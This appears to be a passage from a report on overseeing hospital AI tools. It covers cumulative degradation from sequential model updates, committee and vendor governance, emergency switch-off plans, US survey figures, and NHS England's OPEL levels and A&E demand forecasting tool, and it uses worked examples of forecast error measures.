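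None of the tasks involved a live ward score. The clinical run was also a second attempt, after an earlier run with a different measure failed one of the study's own criteria. The method does not cover changes in the patient population after launch or a series of updates to the same model.

### How acceptable updates can add up to a worse model

Drug regulators have long known that if each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the last, the fifth may be much worse than the first. Statisticians call this bio-creep. After the FDA proposed letting manufacturers update medical software under a plan agreed in advance, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied whether bio-creep could happen there too, in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*.

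Suppose a hospital accepts an update if neither sensitivity nor specificity falls by more than five percentage points and at least one of them improves. The current model's sensitivity and specificity are both 80%. The first update lowers sensitivity to 77.5% and raises specificity to 81.25%, so it passes. The second raises sensitivity to 78.75% and lowers specificity to 78.75%, so it passes too. Both measures are now lower than at the start, and the next pair of updates can lower them again.

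Feng and colleagues simulated a manufacturer that repeatedly proposed updates of this kind. When each update was compared only with the last approved version, about nine were approved on average. Sensitivity ended at 0.715 and specificity at 0.719, compared with 0.788 and 0.787 without any updates.

The proposed remedy was to test each candidate against every version approved so far and to limit the total chance of wrong approvals over a period. Under this rule, sensitivity ended at 0.778 after about one update. Testing only against the original model worked about as well in this simulation, but it failed in another where the candidates first improved and then alternately worsened and improved. Once the model was much better than the original, testing only against the original allowed most of that gain to be lost. Sensitivity ended at 0.749, compared with 0.799 when candidates had to match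 every approved version.

The first simulation was designed to cause a decline, so it shows that a weak rule can permit one, but not how often this happens. In the second, testing against the last version worked well, with a final sensitivity of 0.801. Stricter testing can also delay good updates. When the proposed models improved quickly, the strict rule reached about the same final sensitivity as the other rules, but its average sensitivity over the simulation was lower.

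The strict rule's guarantee also assumes that the patient population stays the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that earlier methods of controlling errors over a series of approvals lose their guarantee when the population changes. Feng and colleagues saw this problem in their own simulations, where the strict rule gave an average sensitivity of 0.69 when the candidates' relative performance kept changing, compared with 0.71 for leaving the original model alone. Hospitals mostly want updates because their patients or practices have changed, so the guarantee will often not hold when they need it.

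Feng and colleagues suggest that experts carry out a full analysis every couple of years, with automatic approval of model updates in between. A hospital could store every approved version of the model and, at each review, score them all on the same recent patients. If an older version outperforms the current one, the hospital could return to it, provided that the record system still supplies its inputs.

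## Who in the hospital approves an update, and who can switch the tool off?

Even if a hospital keeps every approved version of a model, someone needs the authority to choose between them. In the US arrangements with the fullest published descriptions, a committee approves new tools and major changes, and a small group for each tool manages it between those decisions. There is less guidance on the later stages. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* cites a 2024 review by Khan and colleagues, in which 84% of 25 frameworks for introducing clinical AI covered planning but only 24% covered improving a tool after launch. Hospitals largely have to decide for themselves who may switch a tool off, including outside normal working hours.

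### Who owns which decision

*AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), which draws on discussions with health systems, developers and regulators, recommends two teams. The deployment team includes a business owner, who knows the clinical work the tool affects, and a technology owner, who understands the tool. A separate governance team oversees the deployment team and should share no members with it if possible, so that the people who want the tool to succeed do not judge their own work. A tool from a vendor still needs a technology owner inside the hospital, and some health systems give the job to someone in IT.

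For a deterioration tool, a hospital could divide the decisions like this:

| Role | Decides | Leaves to others |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical owner, such as the head of the rapid response service | Whether the tool still suits ward practice, and minor changes | Major changes in who gets an alert |
| Technical owner | Whether the inputs are correct, when a release goes live, how to roll it back | Whether a loss of accuracy is acceptable |
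| Safety lead | Whether the tool contributed to an incident, and who investigates | How to repair the model |
| Governance committee | New tools, major changes, acceptance limits, retirement | Urgent decisions at night |
| Vendor | What changes in the product | Whether the hospital uses it |
| Staff who receive alerts | Whether to act on an alert, and when to report a fault | Changes to settings |

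Joyce and colleagues note that hospitals often lack clear accountability for individual tools. Making many people accountable does not solve this. If a committee, a department head, an executive and the IT staff are all accountable for the same monthly report, each may assume that another has read it. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) found that 74% of US hospitals using predictive models and surveyed in 2024 held more than one person or group accountable for evaluating the models, and 38% held four or five accountable.

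Nurses receive many of the alerts but do not always have a seat on the committee. *Bridging the governance gap in health artificial intelligence* argues for including them in AI governance. This matters for escalation tools because a committee with no ward nurse could approve a lower alert threshold without hearing from the people who would have to make the extra assessments.

### What the committees at UW Health and Duke have done

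UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system, began with a separate working group for each tool. As Liao, Adelaine and colleagues (2022) explain in *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment*, these groups could work quickly, but nobody had an overview of all the models. UW Health therefore added a central committee, which sets common principles and commissions a sub-committee for each tool. Anyone who wants to introduce a model fills in the basic part of a form. If the committee thinks the use is worth pursuing, a sub-committee with the right expertise must complete the form before the model can be approved. The sub-committee keeps meeting after launch, at intervals that suit the tool.

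By 2022 the committee and its sub-committees had overseen ten deployments, two retirements and one decision not to deploy, across nine applications including sepsis and deterioration. One of the retired models forecast busy days in an emergency department so that managers could call in an extra doctor. As the department became busier, the hospital raised its normal staffing and no longer needed the extra shift or the forecast.

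Replacing older versions with better ones is weaker evidence that monitoring works than Liao and colleagues suggest, because a team can replace a model when a better one becomes available without having noticed a fault in the old one. They also define retirement to exclude removal for errors or poor performance, and report no removals of that kind. The case study therefore can't show how the committee would handle a tool that had started to miss patients.

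The committee's scope may also leave a gap. It does not necessarily oversee AI inside an FDA-approved device if the hospital cannot modify the model and its performance is well known. That is reasonable for the example Liao and colleagues give, software that reads photographs of the retina, but it would be a poor rule for a deterioration score, which can drift even if the hospital cannot modify it.

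Duke Health's Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS) Oversight programme was managing 52 models, according to *A framework for the oversight and local deployment* (Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues, 2022). Reviewing each model every three months would mean four reviews a week, which helps explain why the committee has three specialised subcommittees. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* reports that models pass through four phases with checkpoints, one of which is a silent evaluation on live data. Duke AI Health's *Duke Authors Introduce Framework for Clinical Algorithm Oversight* stresses that reviews continue for as long as a model is in use. It doesn't report how many models the committee changed, rejected or withdrew, which would be the best evidence that the reviews matter.

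UC Davis Health publishes a partial count of its oversight committee's decisions. The committee, founded in March 2021, evaluated 20 models, some of them for managing hospital capacity, and approved 14, including some that first had to pass a pilot. It may not have finished reviewing the other six, but it does not approve every model immediately.

### Which changes need the committee?

A committee that had to approve every change to 52 models would delay urgent repairs, but one that approved only changes to the models themselves would miss many changes that affect patients. *From model failure to system harm* recommends revalidation, in proportion to the risk, after any material change to the model, data or software version. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* lists new devices, altered data feeds and redesigned workflows as further reasons for reassessment.

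Hospitals should treat a change to the alert threshold as a change to the tool, even if the model stays the same. In the earlier table, lowering the threshold more than doubled the number of patients staff had to assess, with no change to the model.

| Change | What could go wrong | Who could approve it |
|---|---|---|
| Repair a data feed so that it supplies the approved input again | Scores jump when the correct values return | Technical owner, after telling the clinical owner |
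| Reword an alert without changing who gets it | Staff misread the new wording | Clinical owner |
| Change the threshold or muting period within a range the committee has set | More missed patients or more false alarms | Clinical owner |
| Change them beyond that range | The response team cannot keep up, or patients lose alerts | Committee |
| Send alerts to a different team | Nobody answers, or the answer takes longer | Committee |
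| Upgrade the record system | An input changes its name, unit or timing | Technical owner if test scores match, otherwise the committee |
| Recalibrate, refit or replace the model | Patients lose alerts that were protecting them | Committee |

Record-system upgrades are easy to overlook because the people who plan them may not know which models depend on which fields. The technical owner can check whether an upgrade has in effect changed the hospital's model by running the same test patients through the old and new systems and comparing the scores.

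Minor changes can also add up, as the individually acceptable updates did in Feng and colleagues' simulations. Suppose the clinical owner may approve any change that raises the number of alerts by up to 5%. Ten 5% increases in a row would raise alerts by 63%, from 120 to about 195 per 1,000 stays, without the committee seeing any of the changes. The limit should therefore apply to the total change since the committee's last approval.

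### One update from proposal to release

Suppose the hospital in the running example, with 1,000 stays and 40 deteriorations a month, wants to refit its deterioration model. The chart of missed patients has raised an alarm, and the technical owner has ruled out a fault in the data feed. The clinical owner writes a short proposal describing the problem, the evidence for it and why a smaller correction would not be enough.

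The governance team then assigns a risk class. Joyce and colleagues recommend basing reviews on how severe a safety event could be and how likely it is. A refitted deterioration model could miss a patient who then dies, so it belongs in the highest class even if the team thinks such a death is unlikely. An update that only changes an alert's colour would normally be in the lowest class.

The test report covers the checks described in the previous section. In this example, the candidate finds 26 of the 40 deteriorating patients instead of 24 and raises 110 alerts instead of 120. The committee should ask how many cases each figure is based on. When UW Health silently tested a model that screens inpatients for opioid misuse, two reviewers read the records of 100 hospital encounters and found a sensitivity of 93%. *Deployment of Real-time Natural Language Processing and Deep Learning Clinical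 Decision Support* gives a 95% interval of 66% to 99%, which suggests that only about 14 of the 100 patients were misusing opioids. With so few cases, the test could not distinguish a good model from a mediocre one, though it could detect a badly broken one.

The committee can do more than approve or reject an update. *AEGIS*, a research framework tested on sepsis prediction, uses limits set in advance to sort updates into approval, conditional approval, clinical review and rejection. In this case, the committee might approve the refit on condition that the clinical owner first reads the records of the patients who would no longer trigger an alert.

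Before UW Health launched its opioid screener, hospital committees for inpatient operations, clinical decision support, nursing documentation and experienced users of the record system all approved it. Each committee might notice a problem that the others would miss. But extra approvals take time, and the old version stays in use meanwhile. If the new version finds two more patients a month, a three-month approval process means six more missed patients. For an urgent correction, the committees could meet together.

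Staff then need notice of what will change on their shift, not just the version number and start date. Nurses need to know whether they will get more alerts, whether a score of 65 still means the same thing, and whom to call if a score looks wrong. The response team and any remote reviewers should get the notice too, including those who work only nights.

In a staged release, the hospital starts with a few wards. A short staged release tests the technology and the workload well, but not accuracy. If these wards have a quarter of the patients, there will be about 14 alerts and five deteriorations in two weeks. A doubling to 28 alerts would be very unlikely to happen by chance. But even a candidate with a true sensitivity of 65% would detect two or fewer of the five deteriorations almost a quarter of the time.

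Closer monitoring should continue after the update reaches every ward. For the first few weeks, the technical owner could check inputs and alert counts daily, while the clinical owner reads the record of every patient who deteriorated without an alert. Before launch, the committee should decide what would trigger a rollback, and the technical owner should practise one. The hospital should not release the update until the previous settings, such as the alert threshold, are recorded where staff can find them quickly.

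The last step is to complete the version record. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends that hospitals keep their own record of the deployed version, along with a change log, even if the vendor also keeps one. For each period of use, the record should give the model version, threshold, muting period, source of each input, destination of the alerts, approver and test report. If a patient dies, investigators can then establish which settings applied at the time. Analysts also need the date of each change, because a change in settings can look like drift.

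### When the vendor controls the update

Chang and colleagues report that 80% of hospitals that use predictive models get at least some of them from the company that supplies their record system. Such a hospital may never see the training data, so it can't easily tell whether the developers studied patients like its own. It also may not control when updates are released, so one could arrive in the week that a new ward opens.

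The hospital may not know that a model exists. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that UW Health's committee could miss AI inside a broader product that the vendor does not market as an algorithm. Joyce and colleagues recommend a searchable inventory of every clinical AI tool, with its purpose, intended users and the person accountable for it. An inventory can include only the tools that someone has disclosed, so the purchasing department should ask vendors about embedded models before signing a contract.

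A contract should secure the following:

| Contract term | What it lets the hospital do |
|---|---|
| Written notice of every change, including changes to inputs and default settings | Plan tests and warn staff |
| A version number for every release | Match each score to the software that produced it |
| Test results, with numbers of cases and results for subgroups | Judge whether the evidence applies to its own patients |
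| The right to delay an update or return to the previous version | Avoid a change during a winter surge, or undo a bad one |
| Access to logs of inputs, scores and alerts | Investigate incidents and measure accuracy independently |
| A switch that hospital staff control | Stop alerts without waiting for the vendor's help desk |

Sixty days' notice would allow a month in silent mode and a month to review the results and prepare staff. If the tool flags 120 patients in a month of 1,000 stays, the hospital can estimate alert volume to within about 20 patients either way, but a month has too few deteriorations to measure sensitivity precisely. The hospital can therefore check the workload itself but needs the vendor's results from other hospitals to judge accuracy.

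If an update repairs a dangerous fault, a hospital that uses its right to delay and waits two months for its committee leaves patients exposed to that fault. Urgent safety corrections therefore need a shorter approval route, with the main tests done afterwards. Vendors also can't support every old version forever. A reasonable contract would allow a delay of a few months and require the vendor to justify any update it says can't wait.

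Hospitals have unequal power to get these terms. *U.S. Hospitals Underfund AI Governance as Adoption Accelerates*, a press release from the company Black Book Market Research, advises boards to demand audit rights in all vendor agreements. But a 20-bed hospital is unlikely to persuade a national software company to rewrite its standard contract. Groups of hospitals that buy together would have a better chance.

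*Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* argues that the institution remains responsible for authorising and overseeing the tool locally, whatever the contract says. A vendor's approval process cannot take account of a ward with only one nurse free to answer alerts.

### Switching the tool off

The University of Michigan's committee switched off the Epic Sepsis Model in 2020 after staff had been getting too many false alerts. A committee can deal with a problem like that, but it is much less useful if a software change at 2 a.m. attaches scores to the wrong patients.

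Joyce and colleagues say hospitals should have plans for pausing or decommissioning a tool in an emergency. The plan should name someone on duty at every hour who can order the suspension, such as the senior manager on site, and an on-call technician who can carry it out. Any nurse or doctor should be able to reach both through one phone number. The manager should not need the committee's permission to stop the tool. Restarting it can wait until the clinical and technical owners agree that the fault is gone.

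Some problems justify suspending the tool immediately, such as scores appearing in the wrong patients' records, a major input going completely missing, or more alerts than the response team can answer. A gradual fall in sensitivity may not, because even a poor tool may find patients whom staff would miss.

Suppose a hospital has 40 deteriorating patients a month and the tool flags 24 of them. Staff have come to rely on the tool and now notice only half of the 16 it doesn't flag, so 32 patients are found in total. If the hospital switches the tool off, staff find only half of all 40, or 20. The hospital then misses 12 more patients a month, or almost three a week.

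If the tool's sensitivity halved to 30%, it would find 12 patients and staff would find 14 of the other 28. The total of 26 is still better than the 20 found without the tool. But if staff spent so much time on false alarms that they noticed only 7 of those 28, the total would fall to 19, and the hospital would do slightly better without the tool. These figures are invented, and few hospitals will know how much their staff rely on a tool. The example is still a good reason to consider a rollback, a higher threshold or an extra reviewer before suspending the tool completely, unless its scores are dangerously wrong.

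Medical Economics' *Experts urge safe implementation of AI in health care through new guidance* recommends procedures for switching off a faulty system and returning to manual work. IHI's *Patient Safety AI Considerations for Health Care Systems* (2024), which concerns generative AI, also calls for downtime procedures. For a tool that forecasts patient deterioration, the obvious fallback is a conventional early warning score, with the usual rules for calling the response team.

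That fallback needs staff as well as a form. If a hospital with 200 inpatients had cut its observation rounds from four a day to three after installing the tool, it would have to restore the fourth. At five minutes per patient, that round would take nearly 17 hours of nursing time a day. The hospital should run a drill before a real fault occurs to check whether it can supply those hours and whether newer nurses know how to calculate the score.

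When the tool is suspended, the technician should save a list of patients with recent alerts so that someone can check on them. The screen should show that the score is unavailable, because a blank space could look like a low risk, and an old score left on display would be worse. Ward staff, doctors and the response team need a message when the tool is switched off and another when it is switched back on.

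The hospital should then report the fault through its ordinary patient safety system. Joyce and colleagues describe health systems that send any report that might involve an AI tool to governance staff or an AI specialist. They also suggest an AI flag on the incident form and a simple button for staff to report odd outputs, since near misses are more common than injuries and can reveal the same weakness. Patients are unlikely to report these faults because most don't know the tool exists.

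Missed alerts are the hardest faults to capture this way, because a nurse has no reason to report an alert that never appeared. Every review of a cardiac arrest or an unplanned transfer to intensive care should therefore include the tool's scores from the preceding day. The hospital should also tell the vendor about faults, because other hospitals may be running the same version.

### How many hospitals evaluate their models?

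Chang and colleagues work for the US government's health technology office, which funds a yearly survey by the American Hospital Association. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive models in their record systems, and the next table covers only those hospitals. The figures by hospital type average out close to the second row, so they appear to count hospitals that evaluated most or all of their models.

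| Hospitals using predictive models | Tested accuracy | Tested for bias | Monitored after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, at least a few models | 82% | 74% | 79% |
| All, most or all models | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Members of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent hospitals | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Critical access hospitals (small and remote) | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Government-owned hospitals | 53% | 43% | 48% |
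| For-profit hospitals | 83% | 83% | 81% |

Most of the hospitals missing from the first row answered "don't know". Between 15% and 21% gave that answer, depending on the question, and only about 3% to 5% said they had evaluated no models. The survey goes to the person who knows most about the hospital's health IT. If that person doesn't know whether anyone monitors the models, the hospital probably has an accountability problem even if somebody does.

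The gap between independent hospitals and members of larger systems is wide, but the wording of the question may exaggerate it. Evaluations counted if they used data from the hospital "or health system", so one test at a large teaching hospital could allow every smaller member of its system to answer yes. Yet a model can work at one hospital and fail at another because of a single laboratory code, as the earlier examples of drift show.

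The figures are also self-reported, and 51% of hospitals responded. They cover billing and scheduling models as well as deterioration models, and a hospital could count a single check after launch as monitoring. They are best read as an upper estimate of how many hospitals do the kind of monitoring described earlier in this report.

Between 2023 and 2024, the share of hospitals that had tested most or all of their models rose from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias, according to Chang and colleagues. The share that had tested at least a few models barely changed. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* gives 2023 figures of 61% and 44%, which are close to the results for most or all models. Comparing them with the 2024 figures for at least a few models would therefore exaggerate the improvement. Newer figures should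 follow, as the American Hospital Association (2026) has kept its questions about AI in this year's survey.

### The Joint Commission's guidance and the case for shared monitoring

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, published guidance on the responsible use of AI with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) on 17 September 2025. CHAI (2025) presents it as a basis for health systems' internal governance. Its seven elements include governance structures, continuing quality monitoring and voluntary safety reporting (Becker's Hospital Review, *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations*). The guidance is not binding (Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*).

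In June 2026 CHAI followed it with a set of governance playbooks, and a week later the Joint Commission launched a certification (Healthcare Innovation, *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*). The playbooks cover oversight committees, risk assessment, vendors and management over a tool's lifetime. The certification is voluntary (Digital Health Insights, *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification*, 2026). It assesses the organisation, not individual AI products, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026). A certified hospital therefore has a process for checking its tools, but the deterioration score used on a ward could still be inaccurate.

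Small hospitals may struggle to meet even the voluntary standard. Duane Morris' *Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI Issue Guidance on Provider Use* (2025) advises filling the key roles with people who have technical experience, but a remote hospital with 20 beds may have nobody with that experience. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) warns that falling behind in technology can create a gap in care at rural and independent hospitals.

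Pencina, McClellan and colleagues argue for using outside bodies, such as accreditors and data collaboratives, to strengthen local governance, according to a summary in Duke Health's *Publications*. *Publications* also describes the Trustworthy and Responsible AI Network, a coalition founded in 2024 that has more than 50 members, including health systems and technology companies.

Hospitals that monitor a tool together can detect a fall in its sensitivity much sooner. A hospital with four deteriorations a month would need more than three years to collect the roughly 150 needed to detect a fall from 60% to 50%, while ten such hospitals running the same version could collect them in under four months. They could also share the cost of an analyst and test each vendor update once for the whole group.

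However, pooling can hide a serious failure at one hospital. If a broken data feed cuts the tool's sensitivity from 60% to 20% at one of the ten hospitals, the average falls only to 56%. Pencina and colleagues have argued elsewhere for repeated validation at each site, because data and care differ between hospitals. A shared service would therefore need to check each hospital's inputs and alert rate separately, and pool only the outcomes that are too rare to analyse alone. Each hospital would still have to read the records of the patients the tool missed at its site, and keep someone on duty who can switch the tool off.

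## How should forecasts of emergency demand be used and checked?

Managers can use a forecast of emergency demand to prepare before a hospital fills up, but English hospitals work out their official pressure level from measurements. They use a national scale called the Operational Pressures Escalation Levels (OPEL), which NHS England introduced in 2016.

### Ten measures and four levels

NHS England's *Integrated operational pressures escalation levels (OPEL) framework 2024 to 2026* requires every hospital with a major emergency department to assess itself at least once a day, by 10 a.m. The hospital scores each of ten measures from 0 to 3 points, using the cut-offs in NHS England's *Appendix B* (2024). The table applies these cut-offs to an invented hospital.

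| Measure | Reading | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Average ambulance handover time since midnight | 35 minutes | 2 |
| Emergency patients dealt with inside four hours | 70% | 2 |
| Occupancy of emergency spaces for the sickest patients | 95% | 2 |
| Median time to treatment since midnight | 100 minutes | 1 |
| Emergency patients there for over 12 hours | 6% | 2 |
| Emergency patients waiting for a specialty team, relative to open beds | 4% | 1 |
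| Bed occupancy | 95% | 2 |
| Beds holding patients who no longer need to be there | 16% | 2 |
| Previous day's discharges, relative to beds | 22% | 1 |
| Beds closed for infection control | 1% | 1 |

The total is 16 points out of 30. NHS England converts totals to a score from 0 to 100 so it can compare hospitals with services that use a different number of measures. If the conversion is a simple percentage, this hospital scores 53. A score up to 15 is OPEL 1, up to 40 is OPEL 2, up to 70 is OPEL 3 and anything higher is OPEL 4, so the hospital is at OPEL 3.

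NHS England's *Appendix F* (2024) lists the set actions for each level. At OPEL 3, the hospital reassesses itself at least every four hours, and managers discuss opening temporary beds if the emergency department is crowded. At OPEL 4, it reassesses every two hours, stops non-essential work such as routine blood tests, and may reschedule some planned surgery or cancer treatment if the chief operating officer or someone more senior directs it. Under *Appendix K* (NHS England, 2024), the regional team takes the problem to the national team if a hospital stays at OPEL 4 for more than 48 hours.

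All ten measures describe present conditions or the recent past, so a forecast of 20 extra admissions tomorrow adds no points today, but it can still prompt action. At OPEL 3, hospitals should consider using their plans for a full hospital if they forecast a shortage of beds. A hospital may also take actions meant for a higher level if it can justify them by the risk it perceives, and NHS England wants it to record such decisions. A hospital at OPEL 2 that expects a surge on Monday could therefore arrange extra beds on Friday and still report OPEL 2.

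Keeping forecasts out of the score seems sensible. If the score included them, regional managers could not tell from it whether a hospital was crowded or only expected to be, and a forecast that was too high could contribute to operations being cancelled.

The score can also understate pressure when a data feed fails. The hospital must then resubmit the last known value, because a blank would make pressure look lower than it is. But if pressure is rising, the old value also makes it look lower. Anyone who compares the score with a forecast should check when each reading was taken.

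The period in the framework's title ends this year. NHS England last updated the framework's page in May 2025 and does not appear to have published a successor. *Escalation and action guide helps to improve care* (Daisley, 2026) announced a newer guide in November, which sets waiting time expectations and escalation triggers for people with mental health needs in emergency care. The guide covers only these patients and does not replace OPEL.

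### The A&E Demand Forecasting Tool

NHS England also gives hospitals a forecast of how many emergency patients to expect, using its A&E Demand Forecasting Tool. A&E, short for accident and emergency, is the British term for the emergency department. NHS England's *FDP Product Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2025) gives the fullest public description of the tool. NHS England developed it with the company Faculty AI from April 2021 and has owned and maintained it alone since Faculty's contract ended in April 2023.

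NHS England's A&E admissions forecasting tool predicts each day's admissions through A&E one to three weeks ahead, in total and by age group. In October 2024 NHS England added forecasts of attendances, meaning everyone who arrives. The model is trained mainly on past admissions and also uses temperature and bank holidays. The tool is intended for bed managers, operational planners, senior emergency staff and NHS England's own regional and national teams. It runs on the NHS Federated Data Platform, where the US company Palantir processes the data, according to NHS England's *Accident and emergency admissions forecasting tool FDP product privacy notice*.

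NHS England's *Accident and Emergency (A&E) Forecasting Tool* describes the method as a Bayesian hierarchical time-series model. A time-series model projects patterns in past counts, such as a weekly cycle or a rise every winter. A hierarchical model estimates patterns for many hospitals together, which helps where a small hospital's numbers are erratic. A Bayesian model gives a range of plausible values, and users can see 50% and 95% intervals around each forecast.

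A forecast made one to three weeks ahead comes too late to set a basic nursing roster like the one in Hu and colleagues' study, but early enough to move planned operations or ask staff to change their leave.

In July 2025 NHS England decided to feed the forecasts into the software of its system coordination centres, which oversee pressure across all the hospitals in an area. These centres already receive the hospitals' OPEL data, so their staff can compare current pressure with forecast demand. The change also makes errors matter more, because one bad forecast could affect how several hospitals share their beds, and a coordinator is less likely than a local bed manager to know why a number looks odd.

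Relatively few people use the tool. NHS England piloted it in nine trusts (a trust runs one or more hospitals) and then offered it to 123, according to NHS England's *AI tool improving outcomes for patients by forecasting A&E admissions*. In December 2025 the government's press release *Faster treatments and support for health workers as AI tackles A&E bottlenecks* reported 170 active users a month across 50 organisations, an average of three or four in each. Some of these organisations are regional boards that plan services and don't run hospitals.

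### Who checks the forecasts, and what does "constantly trained" mean?

Users can overlay a past forecast on the admissions that followed to see how accurate it was. NHS England also promises regular quality checks of the tool's output and runs demonstrations to help staff interpret it. The overlay is useful, since many clinical tools show users no track record. But people are poor at spotting a small, steady error on a graph, and a manager who looks only after a bad weekend will get too negative an impression of the tool's accuracy. NHS England's impact assessment gives no schedule for the quality checks, no limit on acceptable error and no indication of who would act if the forecasts got worse.

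One published claim is that the tool is approximately twice as accurate at predicting admissions as a baseline model. A hospital can't do much with this claim without knowing the baseline or how accuracy was measured. If the baseline is off by an average of 12 admissions a day, the tool might be off by 6, which would be useful, but if the baseline is off by 30, the tool might still be off by 15, which would be poor.

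The December press release describes the tool as "constantly trained on seasonal health data". The impact assessment supports at least part of this. Two of the three sources of past admissions are not updated daily, so NHS England adds live daily data from the third. It is less clear whether the software re-estimates the whole model whenever new data arrive, or whether a developer refits it occasionally and otherwise runs the existing model on the latest counts. Frequent refitting is normal for this type of model, because the latest trend is a large part of what it has to learn.

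However, automatic refitting can build a data fault into the forecasts. Retraining could have done this at the Mayo Clinic while troponin results were missing. Someone therefore needs to check the data before each refit, or at least check the forecasts afterwards.

Developers can change the software that prepares NHS England's data only after information governance staff, who deal with privacy and the lawful use of data, have reviewed the change, and both they and a senior member of the data management team have approved it. There seems to be no published rule on who approves a refit or a change to the model itself. When NHS England added more weather data in November 2024, it recorded the change in the impact assessment and had the head of information governance review it. The public can therefore see that the tool gained new inputs, but not whether the forecasts improved.

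An algorithmic transparency record, which publicly describes an algorithm that a UK public body uses, would be the natural place to explain all this. NHS England is listed as a publisher in the government's repository, *Algorithmic transparency records*, but no record for the forecasting tool appears to exist. This may not break any rule, since *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* requires records from central government departments and encourages them elsewhere. Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) describes plans to extend the scheme to more agencies that work at arm's length from ministers. NHS England could publish a record voluntarily, and most of the text already exists.

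### Can a forecast of bed numbers harm a patient?

NHS England claims in its impact assessment that the data in the tool pose no risk to individuals, because the tool is for planning capacity and does not influence decisions about individual patients' care. In an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Accident and Emergency Departments* (2026), a health minister similarly said that the tool is not a triage or patient-flow tool because it uses anonymous, aggregate data.

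The claim is fairly convincing on privacy. Only four developers can see the patient-level records, which have had direct identifiers removed, and users see only totals. Some totals are small enough to show that five people of a certain age were admitted to a trust on a certain day, but it would be hard to identify anyone from that.

It is wrong as a statement about safety, and NHS England's own list of risks contradicts it. Risk 10 is that the platform becomes inaccessible, which "could cause delays in the management of patient care". NHS England rates the possible harm as significant but the likelihood as remote. If losing the forecast can delay care, a badly wrong forecast surely can too. NHS England gives the same ratings to Risk 11, that poor source data make the tool unreliable.

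Forecast errors can harm patients through their effect on staffing and beds. When a forecast is too low, a hospital may run a normal surgical list on a day when it needs the beds for emergency patients, who then wait on trolleys. *Association between delays to patient admission from the emergency department and all-cause 30-day mortality* (Jones and colleagues, 2022) estimated one extra death for every 82 patients whose move to a ward was delayed beyond six to eight hours after arrival. If forecasts were ten admissions too low on eight days in a winter, and each led to ten such delays, the ratio implies about one extra death.

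The study was observational, and patients who wait a long time may differ from others in ways that the researchers couldn't adjust for. Polish Express' *NHS wprowadza cyfrową selekcję pacjentów* includes the Royal College of Emergency Medicine's estimate of almost 16,000 deaths linked to long waits in England in 2025. That estimate is also based on research of this kind, so the two figures are not independent.

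A forecast that is too high can also harm patients. If managers postpone ten operations for a surge that never comes, ten people wait longer in pain or with a growing tumour, and they may never learn that a forecast contributed to the delay.

### How far out was the forecast?

Three measures cover most of what a hospital needs to know about a demand forecast. They are easiest to see in a made-up example covering a short period, where the tool's 80% interval extends ten admissions above and below its forecast.

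| Day | Forecast | 80% interval | Actual | Actual minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 60 | 50 to 70 | 66 | +6 |
| Tuesday | 56 | 46 to 66 | 52 | −4 |
| Wednesday | 55 | 45 to 65 | 67 | +12 |
| Thursday | 54 | 44 to 64 | 57 | +3 |
| Friday | 58 | 48 to 68 | 56 | −2 |

Mean absolute error is the average size of the forecast errors, ignoring their direction. Here it is (6 + 4 + 12 + 3 + 2) / 5, or 5.4 admissions a day.

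Bias is the average error with plus and minus signs kept. Here it is (6 − 4 + 12 + 3 − 2) / 5, or 3 more admissions a day than forecast. Even a small bias matters because it accumulates. If a tool forecasts three too few admissions every day, by the end of a week the hospital has admitted 21 patients it did not expect, and many of them will still be in bed.

Interval coverage is the share of days on which the actual number fell inside the interval. Here it is four out of five, which matches the intended 80%, but five days are far too few to judge coverage. Even over 100 days, a well-calibrated 80% interval could easily contain anywhere from 72 to 88 of the actual numbers. If it contains only 60, the intervals are too narrow, and any calculation of risk based on them will be wrong.

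Hospitals should calculate all three separately for each forecast horizon, because a forecast made three weeks ahead will usually be worse than one made a week ahead. They should also compare the tool with a very simple forecast, such as the number admitted on the same weekday last week, because a tool that does no better isn't worth using.

An average can also hide large errors on the days that matter most. Suppose one method misses by 3 on 27 ordinary days and by 20 on three surge days, for a mean absolute error of 4.7. Another misses by 5 every day. The first has the lower average error, but it would have left the hospital unprepared for every surge. The monthly report should list results for the busiest tenth of days separately.

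Those days are the hardest to forecast because they often have a cause that was not in the past data. In November 2026, flu cases among inpatients at Nottingham University Hospitals rose from 14 to 60 in a week, and the trust declared a critical incident. Its chief operating officer said the numbers had "surpassed the predicted flu figures", according to IBTimes UK's *NHS Winter Crisis Deepens as Flu and COVID Surge*. This is a reason to compare forecasts with live figures for flu and Covid-19 through the winter, but it isn't evidence against NHS England's tool, because the article does not identify the forecast.

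Hospitals can check demand forecasts quickly because each day adds a new result, and no committee is needed to judge what happened. If daily forecast errors have a standard deviation of about 8 admissions, a hospital has an 80% chance of detecting a bias of 3 admissions a day within about 53 days, and a bias of 8 within about a week. Errors on neighbouring days tend to be similar, so detection takes somewhat longer in practice. For forecasts made three weeks ahead, the hospital must also wait three weeks for the first result.

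### At what risk should a hospital prepare?

Suppose the tool forecasts 60 admissions for next Monday, with an 80% interval of 50 to 70, and the hospital can take 65. A manager who looks only at the central number will do nothing, because 60 is below capacity.

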